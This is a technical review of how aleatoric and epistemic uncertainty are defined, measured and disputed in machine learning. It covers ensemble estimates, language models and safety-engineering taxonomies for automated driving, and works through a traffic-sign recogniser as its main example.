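The recogniser read the muddy sign as "limit 80" with a probability of 60% and "limit 30" with 40%. Suppose the loss is 1 for driving at 30 where the limit is 80, 100 for driving at 80 where the limit is 30, and 0 for driving at the right speed. The expected loss is then 0.6 for driving at 30 and 40 for driving at 80, so the best action is to drive at 30, and the uncertainty is that action's expected loss, 0.6. If the two probabilities are swapped, the best action stays the same but the uncertainty falls to 0.4. The entropy is 0.673 nats in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this change in expected loss. Entropy and variance are the special cases of $h$ for logarithmic and squared loss, respectively.

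The next step is to ask how much new data would help. If $p_n$ describes the beliefs after $n$ training examples, the expected reduction from $m$ more is

$$h[p_n] - \mathbb{E}\left[h[p_{n+m}]\right]$$

The average runs over the examples that a particular plan for collecting data would produce. A plan to photograph a new sign design will reduce the uncertainty about that sign far more than a plan to photograph more of the old signs. As $m$ grows without limit, the expected reduction becomes the reducible part of the uncertainty, and the rest is irreducible. Both parts depend on the loss, the training method and the plan. This fits the coin-toss example above, because consulting the highway code is a different plan.

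Nobody has unlimited data, so Bickford Smith and colleagues advise engineers to pay less attention to the limit and to estimate the reduction for an amount of data they could really collect. An engineer needs this estimate to decide whether to label another thousand pictures. It is difficult to calculate because the new pictures don't exist yet. The engineer has to simulate them with the current model, and the simulation is likely to be less accurate the further ahead it goes.

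The entropy split gives a rough estimate of these quantities. Under certain assumptions, the average entropy of the single predictions estimates the entropy that would remain after unlimited data, and the mutual information estimates the reduction. Suppose a coin is equally likely to have any probability of heads. The mutual information is then 0.193 nats, as above. Unlimited tosses would remove all 0.693 nats of uncertainty if the coin has heads on both sides, but none if it is fair. The figure of 0.193 is an average over all possible coins, so it can be far off for a particular one. Bickford Smith and colleagues confirmed this with models simple enough for exact calculation. The estimates were poor after a few observations and became accurate as the number approached a thousand.

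The approach requires someone to state the loss, which Bickford Smith and colleagues admit is often hard. A network that serves many users will also have a different uncertainty for each of them. But the approach largely removes the disagreement about definitions, because anyone who states the loss, the training method and the plan has said exactly what they mean by "reducible".

### Estimates that move together

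Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are useful only if they can vary separately. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh tested this in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), which Kirchhof and colleagues summarise. They calculated both estimates with twelve methods, including deep ensembles and evidential networks, and compared how the two ranked the same inputs. The rank correlation was between 0.8 and 0.999 for all twelve methods, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

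The estimates were also nearly interchangeable in use. Aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones did, and epistemic estimates predicted disagreement among human labellers about as well as aleatoric ones. Which estimator did best depended more on the task than on whether the estimator was labelled aleatoric or epistemic. Different estimators did best even on two closely related tasks, detecting wrong outputs and deciding when to withhold an output.

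The two estimates can be highly correlated even if the formulas measure different things, since a picture can be both blurry and unusual. A more direct explanation is that classifiers tend to spread their probability more evenly over the classes when an input is unfamiliar, which raises the entropy of each prediction and therefore the aleatoric estimate. More generally, Hüllermeier and colleagues have pointed out that someone who knows too little about an input also knows too little about how noisy it is. The aleatoric estimate is therefore itself epistemically uncertain. Valdenegro-Toro and Mori found that networks that predict numbers output a constant noise variance for unfamiliar inputs, so their aleatoric estimate is unreliable there.

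Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, trace part of the problem to bias. In the earlier example of the blurry picture, the true mean distance is 20 metres and the noise variance is 4. Suppose every network in an ensemble answers 23 metres. A network with a second output for noise learns a variance that matches its typical squared error, so the aleatoric estimate is 4 + 9 = 13. The epistemic estimate is zero because the networks all agree. By Hüllermeier and Waegeman's definition, the aleatoric part should be 4 and the epistemic part 9. The aleatoric estimate wrongly includes the error caused by bias, so an engineer who trusts it will look for a better camera instead of improving the network.

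Engineers have to restrain a network during training to stop it from memorising the data. This restraint, called regularisation, causes systematic errors (bias) even in large networks that are flexible enough to represent almost any relationship. Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated the effect with artificial data in which the true curve swings rapidly with almost no noise on the left and runs smoothly with a lot of noise on the right. A deep ensemble smoothed over the swings. On the left, where its predictions were wrong, it estimated substantial noise and little epistemic uncertainty.

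They also measured how much of the variance between networks an ensemble captures. For comparison, they trained 200 networks, using 10 random starts on each of 20 separate datasets drawn from the same source. An ordinary ensemble of ten, which reflects only the random starts, gave an epistemic estimate below the variance of these 200 networks. The other methods they tested also gave estimates below it, including ensembles that train each member on a resample of the data.

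Jiménez and colleagues therefore recommend treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound and checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. Held-out data alone will not always be enough. In the distance example, engineers could use held-out data to measure the average squared error of 13, but not to determine how much of it was noise. For that, they would need something like repeated measurements of cars that produce the same picture.

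### What a small ensemble cannot show

The size of an ensemble limits which pairs of estimates it can produce. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) worked out these limits for the entropy split in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*.

With five networks and two classes, if the aleatoric part is zero, each network puts 100% on one class, so the networks must split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2. The epistemic part can then only be 0, 0.500 or 0.673 nats. For any value in between, at least one network has to divide its probability between the classes, which adds aleatoric uncertainty.

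Suppose four of the networks give "limit 30" a probability of 100% and the fifth gives it 90%. The aleatoric part is then 0.065 nats and the epistemic part is 0.033 nats. No other set of five predictions with the same total uncertainty has a smaller aleatoric part. So when the networks are this confident about a picture, at least about two thirds of the uncertainty is counted as aleatoric, even if the real cause is a lack of training data.

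For an ensemble of $N$ networks, the impossible pairs all have an aleatoric part of at most $\ln 2 / N$, which is 0.139 nats for five networks and 0.069 for ten. Christensen and colleagues prove their description of the region's boundary only for two classes. For more classes it is a conjecture, although their results from simulations and trained networks agree with it.

The limits matter more as networks improve, because larger networks tend to make more confident predictions. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with 4 to 41 million weights on two standard small-image datasets, and kept three classes out of training to serve as unfamiliar inputs. The larger networks were more accurate and better at detecting the unfamiliar classes, but the epistemic share of their total uncertainty shrank to about 20%. The aleatoric estimate often detected the unfamiliar classes better than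 the epistemic estimate, which is meant for that purpose.

The boundary explains only part of this decline. In a 2025 paper, Kirsch suggested that a large network may behave like an ensemble internally, averaging away differences that would otherwise appear between networks. Adding networks to the ensemble raises the epistemic share again, partly because small ensembles underestimate disagreement on average. But a rule such as "collect more data when the epistemic part exceeds the aleatoric part" will trigger less often as an operator moves to larger networks, even if the training data have not improved.

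### The case for the distinction

Choosing which examples to label is the oldest practical use of the epistemic estimate. Engineers who can label only a few examples often pick those with the highest mutual information, a score called BALD in this setting. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that models trained on examples chosen this way did better than models trained on examples with the highest total uncertainty, so separating the two kinds of uncertainty improved the choice of examples.

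In the same experiments, mutual information was the worse estimate of how much the uncertainty would eventually fall. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that it still works well for choosing examples to label because engineers work in short rounds. They label a few examples, retrain and choose again, so they need to know how much they will learn about the weights from the next label. In the simulations, mutual information estimated this more accurately than it estimated the long-run reduction in uncertainty. Although BALD's success is good evidence for using mutual information to choose examples, it is therefore weak evidence that mutual information measures reducible uncertainty.

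Other researchers have tested each estimate against something outside the model. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, used photographs of faces, with ten people's votes on the emotion in each. A valid aleatoric estimate should be high where the voters disagreed, and a valid epistemic estimate should be high for pictures that the researchers had blurred, darkened or otherwise corrupted. They calculated both estimates from an ensemble of five networks and compared the ensemble with a single network trained to predict how the votes were divided.

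| Outside signal | Measure | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate | Network trained on votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between voters | Rank correlation | 0.657 | 0.586 | 0.671 |
| Corrupted pictures | AUROC | 0.587 | 0.599 | 0.526 |

Each estimate did better than the other on its own signal, as the defence requires. The advantage was clear on voter disagreement, but on corrupted pictures the two estimates were almost level and neither was far above 0.5, the score for pure guessing. The epistemic estimate did better on pictures that contained no face (0.754). It was barely better than guessing at detecting faces from another collection (0.538), which Inoshita and Ueno regard as a harmless change. However, accuracy was about 71% on those faces and 86% on the original ones, so an operator would probably have wanted a warning.

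Inoshita and Ueno then used the epistemic estimate to reject corrupted pictures while keeping ambiguous but uncorrupted faces. With the threshold set to reject 70% of the corrupted pictures, the system kept 18% of the ambiguous faces, compared with 10% when it used a single network's confidence. Rejecting 70% of all pictures at random would have kept 30% of the ambiguous faces. The epistemic estimate was evidently often higher for an ambiguous face than for a corrupted picture, which separating the two kinds of uncertainty should prevent. For the simpler goal of avoiding wrong answers, a single network's confidence worked better than the epistemic estimate.

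The two estimates separate the kinds of uncertainty more cleanly when they come from different sources. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) describes a text classifier with five small prediction modules and one extra output. Disagreement between the modules gives the epistemic estimate. The extra output gives the aleatoric estimate and is trained on examples where human labellers disagreed. On restaurant reviews, where labellers could mark aspects such as service or noise as "unknown", the aleatoric estimate had a correlation of up to 0.785 with the share of labellers who did so, compared with 0.356 for the best competing method.

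The comparison favours the new method because its extra output was trained on human disagreement, the same kind of signal that the test measured. The correlation fell to 0.356 when Mukherjee and colleagues removed that output, and was 0.523 when they trained it to learn a noise variance without using human disagreement. The epistemic estimate's correlation with the classifier's errors was only about 0.3, however they trained the aleatoric estimate. So a system can learn where people disagree if it has examples of disagreement, but most datasets record only one label per item.

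The broadest defence of the distinction is that some decisions require it, however hard it is to measure. Sale and colleagues call it essential in some cases, and their clearest example is control. Suppose a machine has to steady a pendulum whose friction is unknown. A small test push may be worth making, even if it briefly disturbs the pendulum, because it provides information about the friction, though none about the next random gust of air. A controller that treats both uncertainties alike will either run useless tests or skip useful ones.

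Sale, Kotelevskii and colleagues defend the distinction for machine learning in general in a 2026 paper, calling it "meaningful and indispensable" in the title. Two of them, Sale and Hüllermeier, also co-wrote Wimmer's critique of the entropy split, so defending the distinction does not mean defending the usual formulas. The group also agrees that the labels depend on how someone models the problem. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the two words, and ask only that researchers say exactly what they mean by them. The two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that people need to know what they can find out before they act, and neither has shown that people can reliably learn this from a standard ensemble.

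### Language models

The labels are even less stable for a chatbot, because it can ask a question before it answers. Suppose a user types "How long should I boil an egg?" The answer is about 6 minutes for a soft egg and 10 for a hard one, and the user hasn't said which they want. Given only that message, the uncertainty is aleatoric, because the input does not determine the answer. But the uncertainty is also reducible, and therefore epistemic, because the chatbot can ask "Soft or hard?"

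Kirchhof and colleagues use conversations of this kind to update an argument by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen. Uncertainty is epistemic as long as the chatbot can still ask questions, becomes aleatoric when it decides to stop, and becomes epistemic again if it generates another question. One possible objection is that the reply changes the input, so the two labels belong to different problems. This works fairly well for a car that gets a new sensor, because the car's input then includes a new kind of measurement. It is weaker for a chatbot, whose input is text both before and after the reply.

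Researchers have given opposite labels to the same calculation. Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, generate several clarified versions of a question, let the model answer each one, and measure how much the answers disagree. If $x$ is the question, $c$ a clarification and $Y$ the answer, the disagreement is

$$H[P(Y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_c\, H[P(Y \mid x, c)]$$

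This is the same entropy split, with different clarifications in place of different networks. If "soft" and "hard" are equally likely and the model is certain of a different answer for each, the total entropy is 0.693 nats, the entropy left after clarification is zero, and the disagreement is 0.693 nats. Hou and colleagues call this disagreement aleatoric because it comes from the input. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) object in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* that aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible, yet Hou and colleagues also suggest asking the user for clarification, which would reduce it.

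Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as whatever an available experiment can reduce, and they count asking the user, looking something up and rewording the prompt as experiments. By this definition, the egg question is epistemic for a chatbot in conversation and aleatoric for a program that answers a thousand stored messages overnight. The measured uncertainty is 0.693 in every case, and the chatbot should ask the user under either name. A designer benefits more from knowing which experiment would reduce the uncertainty than from knowing which name applies.

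The usual way of calculating the epistemic part, which is to estimate the mutual information between the outcome and the weights, is also impractical at the scale of these models, as Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*. They used the gradient method instead, and tracked several kinds of uncertainty while five language models worked through school mathematics problems. The aleatoric measures predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of up to 0.78, and the epistemic measure did slightly worse.

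Language adds a difficulty that image classifiers do not have, because many different sentences can express the same answer. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France ten times and answers "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" three times and "The capital is Paris" twice. The entropy over these wordings is 1.03 nats, although all ten answers agree. In *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar group answers that mean the same and calculate the entropy over the groups, which they call semantic entropy. It is zero in this example, and it would be 0.673 nats if six answers meant Paris and four meant Lyon.

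Semantic entropy removes variation in wording, but it measures total uncertainty, so it cannot show whether the remaining variation comes from the model's ignorance, an unclear question or a question with several good answers. If someone asks a model to name a French city, "Paris" and "Lyon" are both correct, so high entropy does not indicate an error.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared how uncertainty scores behave in these situations. The scores worked best when each question was clear and had a single answer, so that gaps in the model's knowledge were the only source of doubt. When a question had several valid answers, every method gave higher scores, and correct answers became harder to distinguish from wrong ones. When a question was ambiguous, however, the models tended to settle on one interpretation and answer with apparent confidence, and the scores were lower than for plainly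 wrong answers. In the egg example, a model that always assumes a hard-boiled egg will say "10 minutes" every time, so its semantic entropy will be zero.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues also report in *The Illusion of Certainty* (2025), cited in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), that uncertainty estimates for language models fail on ambiguous questions. This undermines the most obvious design for a careful chatbot, asking for clarification whenever the uncertainty score is high, because ambiguous questions most need clarification but can easily receive a low score.

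## How do safety engineers classify uncertainty?

The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" often give an engineer too little to act on, even when nobody disputes them. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) keeps both labels and classifies a pedestrian's sudden appearance in the lane and a brake failure as aleatoric. A car can allow for pedestrians by slowing down near pavements, but a brake failure requires a second brake circuit. Safety engineers have therefore defined classes that help them choose a remedy, usually based on where the uncertainty comes from.

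These schemes can be compared using four faults that might affect a sign recogniser built for passenger cars in Germany. First, the lens might be dirty. Second, the car might pass a wildlife warning sign so rare that the training data contain only a handful of pictures of it. Third, the government might introduce a new sign after training has finished. Fourth, the owner might ship the car to the United States.

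### Model fit, input quality and scope compliance

Kläs and Vollmer published the most practical of these schemes in 2018. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty* (Kläs, 2018) describes it as an onion with three layers.

The innermost layer is model fit, the error that remains when the recogniser gets good pictures in the conditions engineers built it for. Engineers measure it by counting errors on held-out test data. If the recogniser misreads 50 of 10,000 clear test pictures, the error rate is 0.5%, and the true rate very probably lies between 0.4% and 0.7%. This layer includes both kinds of uncertainty in the two-way split, because the error comes from bias, variance and irreducible noise.

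The middle layer is input quality, the extra error that comes from blur, bad light or dirt. Engineers measure it by testing the recogniser on pictures of varying quality. If it misreads 8% of the pictures taken through a dirty lens, 7.5 percentage points are due to input quality. The car can use the 8% figure only if it can detect the dirt while driving. Kläs notes that information such as low resolution helps to predict errors but does not help a network name the sign, so training tends to discard it. One solution is a separate model that estimates only the uncertainty. Pictures with severe defects are scarce, so engineers may have to add artificial fog or glare to ordinary ones.

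Kläs and Vollmer call this layer "data quality", meaning the condition of the picture the recogniser is processing now, compared with the clean pictures used to test it. The effect of wrong labels in the training set appears under model fit instead, because they make the recogniser worse in all weather conditions. Later work in the same line of research, such as *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022), uses the clearer term "input quality".

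The outer layer is scope compliance, the likelihood that the car is using the recogniser within the conditions for which engineers built and tested it. Kläs defines a scope by time, place and subject, for example all valid traffic signs in Germany as seen from passenger cars in 2016. A car in the United States is outside that scope, and so is a car in Germany that encounters a sign introduced in 2017. Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 signs that year. A car can check some boundaries directly, for example by using GPS to find its location. For boundaries that nobody thought of, it needs a detector for unfamiliar inputs.

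Each layer relies on the others. The 0.5% error rate applies only to good pictures within the scope. The adjustment for dirt takes that 0.5% as its baseline, and it too applies only within the scope. Once the car leaves the scope, neither figure has any statistical support, however clean the lens. A cautious engineer might therefore count every reading outside the scope as wrong. If $u$ is the error rate within the scope and $p$ is the probability of being outside it, the overall uncertainty is

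$$1-(1-u)(1-p)$$

With a 2% chance of being outside the scope, this gives a combined uncertainty of 2.5% for a clean lens and 9.8% for a dirty one. Halving the recogniser's own error rate would lower the 2.5% only to 2.2%, so when the lens is clean the engineers would gain more from a better check of the scope. The chance of being outside the scope grows as the recogniser ages. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) estimates this growth from where the fleet has driven and how often signs have changed.

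The rare wildlife warning is the hardest of the four faults for this scheme to handle. The sign is within the intended scope and the picture may be perfect, so errors on it belong to model fit. But if the sign appears in one picture in a thousand and the recogniser misreads half of those, the misreadings add only 0.05 percentage points to the average error. Engineers would have to count errors separately for each sign to notice the problem. If the test data don't include the sign at all, the fault belongs to scope compliance instead, because the test no longer represents the intended scope.

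The three layers have spread beyond cars. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) applies them to medical classifiers. They have also influenced a German specification, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which covers "sources and layers of uncertainty" in its main text and the aleatoric and epistemic types in an annex. The specification's adoption of the layers is not independent support for them, because Kläs was deputy chairman of the group that wrote it and his institute, Fraunhofer IESE, contributed to the writing.

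### Ontological uncertainty and the unseen planet

Kläs and Vollmer's outer layer includes everything beyond the scope, whether or not anyone thought of it. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2020) put the things nobody thought of in a separate class, ontological uncertainty, which they define as complete ignorance, in a model, of some relevant aspect of the system.

They explain it with an imaginary universe of two perfectly uniform planets. An astronomer who knows the planets' positions and speeds at the start can use Newton's laws to calculate their exact positions at any later time. Alternatively, she can record their positions repeatedly and calculate how likely each planet is to be in any region of space.

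Her records, like the weather forecaster's, leave aleatoric uncertainty about a planet's position at any given moment and epistemic uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Calculations from Newton's laws can have epistemic uncertainty too. The laws still hold if the planets are lumpy, but a calculation that treats each planet as a point is slightly wrong. She could correct the error if she knew how each planet's mass was distributed.

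Then the planets leave their predicted paths because an unseen third planet is pulling on them. Both models fail, and a longer record of the old orbits would not have prevented it. The astronomer has to rebuild both models to include the third planet. Even before anyone saw the strange motion, it was possible that the models left out something like this. That possibility is called ontological uncertainty.

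Gansch and Adee admit that the boundary between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred. As a rule of thumb, they say epistemic uncertainty concerns how accurate a model is, and ontological uncertainty concerns whether it is correct at all. They also treat surprise as a sign of ontological uncertainty. The classification therefore depends on what people have thought of. Once the astronomer suspects a third planet, her uncertainty about it becomes epistemic, because she knows what knowledge she lacks.

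Their worked example has the same difficulty. A camera system sorts objects into cars and pedestrians, and its designers estimate that 60% of the objects it meets will be cars, 30% pedestrians and 10% something unknown. The 10% represents ontological uncertainty. Including it reminds the designers that their list of classes is incomplete, but they have no data to calculate it from before the system is on the road. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives ontological uncertainty as an example of something that a network, or even the whole system around it, may be unable to quantify.

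### Four ways to deal with uncertainty

Gansch and Adee also sort the remedies into four categories, adapted from an older classification of ways to handle faults. Prevention avoids the uncertainty, for example with a simpler design or by allowing the car to drive itself only on motorways. Removal reduces it through safety analysis during development, or by recording what cars encounter after release and updating them. Tolerance allows the system to work despite the uncertainty, for example with several sensors that have overlapping views, or with networks that output their own uncertainty. Forecasting estimates how much uncertainty is left and how often surprises will occur, which a manufacturer needs to know before release. Prevention should come first because it makes further measures unnecessary.

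They think tolerance can hardly cope with unknown unknowns, because engineers can build only what they know into a system. A second sign recogniser, trained separately from the first, may well catch the first one's mistakes on familiar signs. But if both have the same list of signs, neither has an output for a sign introduced last month. Removal during use works better, since someone can notice the new sign in the recordings and add it to the list, but some cars will meet the sign before that happens.

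Elsewhere in the paper, Gansch and Adee write that a system needs tolerance to cope with unforeseen scenarios. The two statements are compatible if "unforeseen" includes new combinations of familiar things. Engineers may never have tested a dirty lens at sunset in fog, but a radar or a map can still help. Preparing for a kind of thing that is missing from every part of the system is much harder.

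### A formula for each source

Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023), in *Standardizing the Probabilistic Sources of Uncertainty*, derive their classes from one formula. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the training pictures and their labels, $x^*$ a new picture, $y^*$ its label and $M$ a possible model. The chain rule of probability gives

$$p(x^*, y^* \mid X, Y) = \underbrace{p(x^* \mid X)}_{\text{domain}} \int \underbrace{p(M \mid x^*, X, Y)}_{\text{epistemic}}\; \underbrace{p(y^* \mid x^*, X, Y, M)}_{\text{aleatoric}}\, dM$$

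The domain term is low when a picture is unlike the training pictures. It involves neither labels nor a sign recogniser, so engineers can estimate it before training one. As usual, the epistemic term describes disagreement between plausible models, and the aleatoric term describes variation in the answer under any one model.

Many researchers count unfamiliar pictures as a source of epistemic uncertainty. Brando and colleagues use a simple curve-fitting example to show why a separate domain term is useful. In a region with few data points, the domain term was low, but the networks in their ensemble drew nearly the same curve, so disagreement among the networks alone would have given no warning.

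The dominant term also suggests a diagnosis. If aleatoric uncertainty dominates, the input probably lacks information the task needs. If domain uncertainty dominates, the data in use have probably changed. If epistemic uncertainty dominates, Brando and colleagues suspect that the family of models is too restrictive or biased. Jiménez and colleagues found that networks that share a bias can agree with each other, so this last diagnosis is the least reliable.

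Brando and colleagues assume that noise in the input is negligible and leave it out of their formula. If mud on the lens hides part of a sign, the missing information counts as aleatoric uncertainty, but no term describes the condition of the camera. They also demonstrate the terms only on a curve with one input. A photograph has many thousands of pixels, so its probability is much harder to estimate.

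### Uncertainty about the safety argument

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, distinguish uncertainty in the environment (traffic is complex and unpredictable), in observations (sensors and datasets are imperfect) and in the technical system (the network may have learned the wrong thing). A manufacturer can estimate all three well and still be wrong to believe that a car is safe. Burton and Herd therefore add a fourth class, assurance uncertainty, which is a lack of confidence that the safety argument is complete and valid, and that it will stay valid.

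They grade this doubt with four levels borrowed from the economist Sheila Dow. The examples here apply the levels to the sign recogniser.

| Level | What is in doubt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outcome of a chance event | Mud may or may not hit the lens today |
| 2 | The exact value of a probability | The error rate is somewhere between 0.4% and 0.7% |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | The test may include too few pictures taken at night |
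| 4 | Whether anyone understands what produces the outcomes | The list of conditions to test may lack an important one |

Testing on another 10,000 pictures from the same source would narrow the range at level 2 but would not change levels 3 and 4. A very precise error rate can therefore come from poorly chosen pictures. A second scale rates each level from certainty through mild and severe uncertainty to ignorance. Burton and Herd call an argument highly confident if its claims have no more than mild uncertainty at all four levels. Ignorance at level 4 is their version of ontological uncertainty, and only someone with knowledge from outside the system can resolve it.

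Safety engineers have applied the scales to a network that detects pedestrians. Nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like, so the claim that engineers have described all relevant inputs may be severely uncertain (level 4). A common safeguard is a filter that detects unfamiliar inputs, but engineers can't say exactly which inputs are unfamiliar without first defining the familiar ones. Unfamiliar inputs are also too rare to provide much test data.

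One remedy is to change the task so that the car detects all obstacles, human or not. The car can then brake for a kangaroo without having a class for kangaroos, which suggests that Gansch and Adee are somewhat too pessimistic about tolerance. This remedy does not work for traffic signs, because the right response depends on what the sign means.

The method is a theoretical proposal, and its grades depend on judgement, so two assessors could easily disagree about whether an uncertainty is mild or severe. Its main practical use is to show which part of an argument needs more evidence. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) restates assurance uncertainty in the more familiar terms of residual risk, which must be acceptable by society's standards before anyone can call the car safe.

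### The four faults compared

The creators of these schemes did not classify all four faults themselves, so many of the entries below follow from their definitions.

| Fault | Kläs and Vollmer | Gansch and Adee | Brando and colleagues | Burton and Herd | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty lens | Input quality | Aleatoric (when it happens), epistemic (its effect) | Aleatoric, or domain if all training pictures were clean | Observation | Clean the lens, reject the picture or use a map |
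| Rare sign | Model fit, or scope compliance if the test data lack it | Epistemic | Domain, and epistemic if the models disagree | Observation | Collect more pictures of it and test it separately |
| New sign | Scope compliance | Ontological if nobody allowed for it | Domain if it looks unfamiliar | Environment | Watch for changes, add the sign and retrain |
| Car abroad | Scope compliance | Epistemic | Domain | Environment | Switch the recogniser off, or train and test it for that country |

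The names differ in every row, but the remedies are usually the same. Someone who classifies the dirty lens as an input quality problem will clean it, and so will someone who classifies it as aleatoric uncertainty, provided they conclude, as Brando and colleagues do, that the picture lacks information. Someone who assumes that all aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible may leave the lens dirty, even though cleaning it would reduce the uncertainty.

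The schemes mostly serve different people. A programmer who wants the car to estimate its current chance of error can use Kläs and Vollmer's layers, because each has its own measurement. Gansch and Adee's classes are more useful to a team deciding whether to collect more data or rethink its list of signs. An assessor can use Burton and Herd's levels to find weak claims in a safety case. Brando and colleagues' formula suits researchers who need to state exactly which probability they are estimating.

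A single scheme can miss the difference between the new sign and the car abroad. Both are failures of scope compliance, but the engineers knew about foreign countries from the start and could have programmed a check of the car's position. They could not have listed a sign that did not exist yet. Gansch and Adee's classes separate the two cases, although a check of the date would at least have shown that the car's list was old.

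The schemes differ in how they treat concept drift, such as when a sign looks the same but changes its meaning. Suppose a new law raises the limit that a familiar sign stands for. The sign's image is as common in the training data as before, so Brando and colleagues' domain term does not detect the change, and the models may all still predict the old meaning. A manufacturer who relied on the formula alone would miss the change. Kläs treats concept drift as a special case of failed scope compliance.

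### Newer schemes

In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, also known as ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in cars. It covers the whole life of an AI system, from safety requirements and data to the evidence for a safety argument. The final draft has a section on deriving safety requirements "to manage uncertainty" and another on classes of root causes. ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026.

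Abrecht and colleagues, who work at Bosch, report that their list of "safety concerns" helped to inspire it. The list has fourteen entries in four groups: the open world, the data, the characteristics of neural networks, and the evaluation. The groups partly serve to divide the work between teams. A rare sign falls under insufficient coverage of the open world, and a new sign under distribution shift over time. The list leaves out deliberate use outside the intended conditions, which Kläs and Vollmer's outer layer covers.

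Their scheme also traces how a concern leads to harm. Suppose the training data contain nothing like a new sign that requires drivers to stop. This weakness has no effect until the car meets the sign and the network misreads it. If the network mistakes it for another sign that requires stopping, the car stops anyway and no hazard follows. Estimating the network's uncertainty would not distinguish this harmless error from a dangerous one, because the reading is equally wrong in both cases.

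*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the ISO specification to a sign recogniser and includes several of the remedies in the table. A preprocessing step can reject pictures that show camera damage or dead pixels before they reach the network, and the car can then switch to a safe state. The example also merges several rare wildlife warning signs into one class to balance the data. This solves the shortage of pictures, but the recogniser can no longer show the driver which animal to expect.

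*Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (Zhang, Yue and He, 2026) proposes a much longer list for systems built from several language models, and illustrates it with a system for diagnosing heart disease from ultrasound. The list includes uncertainty about how people and programs interpret a result, which the older schemes largely leave out. For example, one program might treat a heart rate of 140 beats per minute as an emergency, while another, designed for children, treats it as normal for a newborn. The measurement is correct and both programs may be sure of their answers, but together they may produce the wrong plan. The scheme builds on an existing standard for describing uncertainty, but so far the evidence for it comes only from the heart disease system.

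Zhang and colleagues also use "ontological" in nearly the opposite sense to Gansch and Adee. Zhang and colleagues apply it to uncertainty in the world itself, which remains even with complete information and includes aleatoric uncertainty. A team that finds "ontological uncertainty" in a safety report should therefore check the definition before deciding what to do. The team should look for what the model leaves out if the report uses Gansch and Adee's sense, but looking won't remove the uncertainty that Zhang and colleagues describe.

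## How do defects in data make predictions uncertain?

Kläs and Vollmer's innermost layer merges wrong labels with other causes of error into a single error rate. To lower that rate, engineers have to separate the causes again, because relabelling the data will not help if the problem is a poor sensor that needs replacing. Defects in data can also be expensive. The software company Unity Technologies lost an estimated $110 million in revenue after corrupted training data weakened the models behind its advertising, according to Krapf's *Modeling and Addressing Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

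Gruber and colleagues point out that even a very flexible network can fit the truth only if the data contain every relevant input, measured without error. They analyse several defects with the same device. Let $X$ be the recorded inputs, $Y$ the recorded outcome, and $Z$ something relevant that the dataset lacks, such as an unrecorded cause or the sharp version of a blurred picture. The best that any network can learn from the data is then

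$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\, P(z \mid x)$$

This is the average of the probabilities for each possible $z$, weighted by how common that $z$ is among cases with input $x$.

### Unrecorded variables

Suppose a plant uses a network to predict from vibration readings whether a bearing will fail within a year. Half the bearings come from supplier A and half from supplier B, but nobody records which. At a certain level of vibration, 90% of A's bearings fail and 10% of B's. Without the supplier's name, the best possible prediction is 50%. The variance of the outcome splits into two parts:

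$$\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_Z\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x, Z)\right] + \mathbb{E}_Z\left[\left(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x, Z] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x]\right)^2\right]$$

The first part is the randomness that remains when the supplier is known, which is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for both suppliers. The second part is the squared error from not knowing the supplier. The prediction is 40 percentage points off for every bearing, so this part is 0.4² = 0.16. The total is 0.25.

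The figures are the same as for the two networks that gave "limit 30" probabilities of 90% and 10%, but here an ensemble would not reveal the 0.16. Every network trained without the supplier's name learns to predict 50%, so the ensemble would estimate aleatoric uncertainty at 0.25 and epistemic uncertainty at zero.

By Gruber and colleagues' definition, all of the 0.25 is aleatoric as long as vibration is the only input. For a model that also uses the supplier's name, only the 0.09 is aleatoric, and the 0.16 counts as epistemic because it comes from missing information. If the plant starts recording suppliers and retrains the network, the 0.16 disappears, even though the bearings are the same. More records of vibration alone would not have removed it. The people who design a dataset therefore partly decide how much of the uncertainty will be aleatoric.

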